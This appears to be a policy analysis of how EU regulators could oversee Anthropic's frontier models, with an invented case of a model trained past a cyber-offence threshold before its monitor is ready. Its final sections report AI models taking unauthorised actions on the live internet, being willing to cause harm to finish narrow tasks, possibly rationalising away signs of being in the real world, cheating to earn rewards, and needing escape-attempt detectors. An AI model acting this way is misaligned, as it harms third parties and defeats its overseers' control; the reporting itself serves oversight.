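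This goes well beyond the Commission's powers under the AI Act. The EU would need either a new law or the companies' consent. It could not simply send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, though it might require companies to admit them as a condition of selling in Europe. In June, the US government barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from access to the company's best models, so it would be unlikely to welcome a team of European officials.

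In early November, Hungary was one of six EU countries that had not chosen a national authority to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, according to mitk.am. Ten others had made only a provisional choice. These authorities do not supervise Anthropic's models, but the delays make it harder for Hungary and the other governments to demand stricter oversight.

On 1 December, EU ministers meeting in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety. France and Estonia stressed international cooperation, Poland wanted more investment, and Germany wanted Europe to catch up in building advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary's safety team is still only a proposal, and supporting a global agreement does not mean supporting the power to stop a company's training.

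Tanács said that Amodei had made similar suggestions in a new essay, including a role for independent experts during development and testing. But the minister argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. Under Hungary's plan, officials could stop a model, whereas Anthropic has promised only to admit outside evaluators.

### What Anthropic has at stake in Brussels

Anthropic has more political credibility to lose in Brussels than a company that opposes regulation. It publicly supported the Code before signing it. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. He proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

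The EU is one of the few major powers seeking an international agreement of this kind. If Anthropic broke the Code, it would embarrass a potential ally, weaken its own case for stronger rules, and give critics new evidence that its support for them is tactical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

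A dispute could also weaken Anthropic's influence. The ministers' remarks on 1 December followed Amodei's essay. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. Virkkunen cited that announcement as proof that Europe needs very strong cybersecurity, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Ministers will take such warnings less seriously if they stop trusting the company that makes them.

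None of this proves that Anthropic considers Brussels when it decides whether to continue with a model. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause and accepted serious criticism for doing so, so concern for its reputation does not always determine its decisions.

The best evidence would be a costly decision that Anthropic would not otherwise have made. For example, it might delay a finished model everywhere because the model failed the criteria in its EU framework, even though the RSP allowed the release and a competitor was ahead. Internal records from the time would be more convincing than a later statement to the press. It would also be some evidence if Anthropic gave the AI Office access to a model well before release, or argued for stricter limits when the Code comes up for review.

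The evidence is weak. Officials described Anthropic's early notice of its July incidents as voluntary, but OpenAI gave the same notice, and both companies knew that the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is some evidence, although it took months to arrange and did not include the newest version.

The pause in new releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November was more costly, but Amodei did not present it as a response to European pressure. If Anthropic withheld a model only in Europe, that would be evidence that Brussels affects where the company sells its models, but not whether it builds them.

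## What would happen if Anthropic went ahead with a safeguard unmet?

The consequences would depend mostly on whether Anthropic sold the model in the EU. It could probably train the model further, use it internally or sell it elsewhere without penalty. Selling it in the EU would be a breach unless Anthropic could justify the remaining risk. However, the missing safeguard might well be ready before the Commission finished a case.

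### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. On 1 February 2027, Anthropic's tests show that a new model has reached a cyber-offence tier in the company's EU framework. At that tier, the framework requires a monitor that stops the model from attacking computer systems, whether or not a user asked it to. The monitor will not be ready until 2 August. A competitor plans to release a comparable model on 1 March.

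The model comes from a new pre-training run, so the Commission cannot treat it as a version of a Claude model already on sale. Anthropic has notified the Commission of the run and sent it the framework. The RSP does not require a delay because it has no threshold for cyber offence.

Following the Code would mean waiting until August. The table compares four other choices, assuming that any release would take place on 1 March. Points marked "clear" rest on clear text, those marked "disputed" rest on a contested reading, and those marked "guess" are predictions of what the Commission or customers would do.

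| | Duty | What the AI Office would know | Strongest step | Time | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue training** | Measure 4.2 of the Code (clear); Article 55 (disputed) | That the run exists, but nothing about the monitor before release (clear) | Request for information (disputed before release) | Weeks or months (guess) | Very little (guess) |
| **Use it internally** | Measure 4.2 (clear); Article 55 (disputed) | Nothing by a fixed date, unless a serious incident occurs (clear) | Test the model or order a halt (disputed) | Months, then probably a court case (guess) | Little, unless the model causes harm (guess) |
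| **Release it outside the EU only** | Measure 4.2 (disputed); Article 55 does not apply if the model stays off the EU market (clear) | The public announcement on 1 March, but no Model Report (clear) | Questions about whether the model is really off the EU market (guess) | Weeks (guess) | Some European sales, and complaints from Brussels (guess) |
| **Release it in the EU** | Article 55 and Measure 4.2 (clear) | Anthropic's reasons on 1 March and the test results by 22 March (clear) | Withdrawal and a fine (clear); an interim order (disputed) | Months for an order, about two years for a fine (guess) | Negotiated restrictions (guess) |

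### Continuing to train the model

Anthropic would break Measure 4.2, which covers development, but the Act's exclusion for development work would probably protect it from a fine. The AI Office would also be unlikely to find out in time to object.

The Office should find out later from the Model Report, which must describe how the provider decided to proceed with development as well as release, according to the text that Zacherl reproduces. If Anthropic released the model on 2 August with the monitor working, the Office would learn by 23 August that the company had trained it for six months without one. By then, the model would meet Anthropic's criteria, and the Office could probably do little more than ask what the company planned to do next time.

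The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx points out. If Anthropic tested the unfinished model on live systems, it could lose this defence for those tests. The Commission would still have to show that the duties applied to a model that was not for sale.

Further training could also make the planned monitor inadequate, because a more capable model might evade protections designed for the February version. Anthropic would have to test those protections again.

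### Using the model inside the company

As with training, Measure 4.2 applies, but its legal force depends on Article 55. The case for applying Article 55 is stronger if staff in Anthropic's European offices use the model.

The Office might get an indirect warning from the six-monthly update to the report on Anthropic's most capable released model. If Anthropic used the new model to develop the released one further, the update should mention this in general terms, but it would not have to include the fact that the new model lacked a monitor.

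Anthropic would take a greater legal risk if it hid the problem after the Office asked about it, because a misleading answer is "finable on its own", as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

If the unmonitored model broke into a European company by itself, the Code would require Anthropic to report the break-in within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Commission would probably also argue that the escape had brought the model under the Act.

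### Releasing it everywhere except the EU

Anthropic could lawfully go ahead with a safeguard unmet if it kept the model off the EU market. The AI Office would hear about the release from the news and could ask how Anthropic was blocking European customers and what its American customers were building.

The cost would be lost sales. If the EU provides 10% of Anthropic's revenue, the illustrative share used earlier, sales there are worth about $130 million a week. Over the 22 weeks from 1 March to 2 August, Anthropic would lose about $2.9 billion if every EU customer left. The real loss would be much smaller, because most customers could keep using older Claude models.

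EU officials would probably complain, as they did over Mythos. Their complaint would be awkward, however, because Anthropic would be following the Code's recommendation by withholding an inadequately protected model from Europe.

### Releasing it in the EU

The duties clearly apply here. Anthropic would have to explain in its Model Report why it had released the model without a protection that its own framework required. Unless other safeguards made up for the missing monitor, Anthropic would breach the Code and have difficulty showing that it had met Article 55.

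The quickest formal remedy is for the European Commission to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. The power is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of a breach, based on the evidence available before a full examination. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.

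The Commission could find much of the evidence of a breach in Anthropic's own report, but urgency would be harder to prove. With a comparable model already on sale, Anthropic could argue that removing its own would hardly reduce the danger. The Commission could reply that two unprotected models are more dangerous than one, especially if either can attack systems by itself.

Anthropic could also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions on evaluations and fines, and Article 93 of the Act does not mention interim orders. A court might find that the Commission had given itself a new power, or that its power to restrict and withdraw models already covers such orders. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might prefer to request a restriction under Article 93.

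If the Commission wanted to test the model first, under the regulation it could ask for as much access as Anthropic's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It could also have Anthropic switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing.

The regulation sets no deadline for the Office to act, so the best guide is how it responded to the test incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. The company had also supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews. According to ECO, the Office sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, 14 weeks after the disclosure. At that pace, it would send similar questions about the hypothetical model in early June, about eight weeks before the monitor was ready. The Office could move faster for a model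 on sale with a known defect, though it has not yet had to.

If Anthropic had to withdraw the model in early June, it would lose at most eight weeks of European sales, or about $1 billion on the same illustrative figures. If it had withheld the model from Europe from the start, it could have lost up to 22 weeks of sales. The Commission's slow pace would therefore make it more profitable to release the model and risk an order than to withhold it. Anthropic would have to weigh this against the damage to its reputation from taking a model away from customers who relied on it.

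A fine could reverse that calculation. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and it can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends. For a breach that ended on 2 August 2027, it would have until August 2032. Each request for information restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten. Anthropic could therefore still be fined after installing the monitor in August. If a case took two years, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion even if Anthropic's revenue had stopped growing in late 2026.

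A negotiated outcome is still the most likely. Anthropic might offer to restrict the model to selected customers until the monitor passed an agreed test, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. Under the new regulation, the Commission may reopen a closed case if the company breaks such a commitment, which makes it harder to abandon.

### Legal ways round a breach

#### Judging the remaining risk acceptable

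Anthropic could argue that account monitoring, rapid blocking and limits on the model's tools reduce the risk enough without the planned monitor. Of the four ways to go ahead without the safeguard, this would give the Office the most to test. The Office can read the justification in the Model Report, ask for more samples from the tests, and then try the attacks itself.

The competitor's release would help less than Anthropic might hope. The Code can exempt a provider from outside testing, among other things, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the provider must know the reference model in detail, and Anthropic would not normally know a rival's closed model that well. The Office must also have received a Model Report on the reference model, unless that model came out before the Code.

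#### Redefining the tier

Anthropic could raise the level of hacking ability at which the framework requires the monitor. If it gave a technical reason, such as that the February test had exaggerated the model's abilities, the Office's experts could check the claim by repeating the test. If it argued instead that society should tolerate more risk, they could not settle the question by experiment.

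This route would also alert the Office early. The Code requires a provider to confirm its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model. It is unclear whether that deadline covers updates. If it does, Anthropic would have to confirm the new tier by 15 February and the Office would receive it by 22 February, a week before the release.

#### Releasing to vetted users only

The Code itself suggests vetted access as a safeguard, so Anthropic might not be in breach. The Office could check who had access, how Anthropic chose them and whether they kept the model secure.

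Vetting users works better against criminals than against a model that acts by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute was a trustworthy user and had deliberately given the model internet access. The model was running without its cyber safeguards so that the institute could measure its abilities. If Anthropic went ahead with a safeguard unmet, it would therefore need to restrict what the model could reach as well as who could use it.

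#### Leaving the Code

If Anthropic left the Code, Measure 4.2 would no longer bind it. Leaving would help most with training and internal use, where the Code is clearer than the Act, but penalties are also least likely there. To release a model in the EU, Anthropic would still need a justification under Article 55 that the Office could test. Leaving just before the release would give the Office an obvious reason to look closely.

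### What Anthropic did in the summer of 2026

The nearest real case began with the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Afterwards, the company paused cyber evaluations of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

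In its post of that date, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security. It had relied largely on test environments being set up correctly when it needed several layers of protection. It used the pause in evaluations to build a tool that detects escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. While training was paused, it built a similar tool for training runs, adjusted to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

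The company also found that the models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and that they may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The hypothetical case is easier in that respect, because the tests reveal the problem six months before the safeguard is ready.

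The main text of the August post does not mention the EU, the Commission or the Code. No published account appears to attribute the pauses to European pressure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compares the pauses with OpenAI's and links them to calls for the whole industry to slow down.

European pressure may still have played some part. The Commission was in talks with Anthropic by 31 July, as Reuters reported, and gained its enforcement powers two days later. But Anthropic had already slowed its work for safety reasons earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating to earn rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability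 and privacy work. These are the company's own accounts, but they suggest it did not need a regulator's threat to accept short delays.

The summer pauses went further than anything the AI Office could clearly have ordered, because they affected unreleased models. They were also much easier to accept than a six-month wait, because they lasted weeks, covered only part of the training and came when OpenAI, a main rival, was pausing some of its own work. In the hypothetical six-month wait, Anthropic would have to hold back a finished model while a competitor sold a comparable one.
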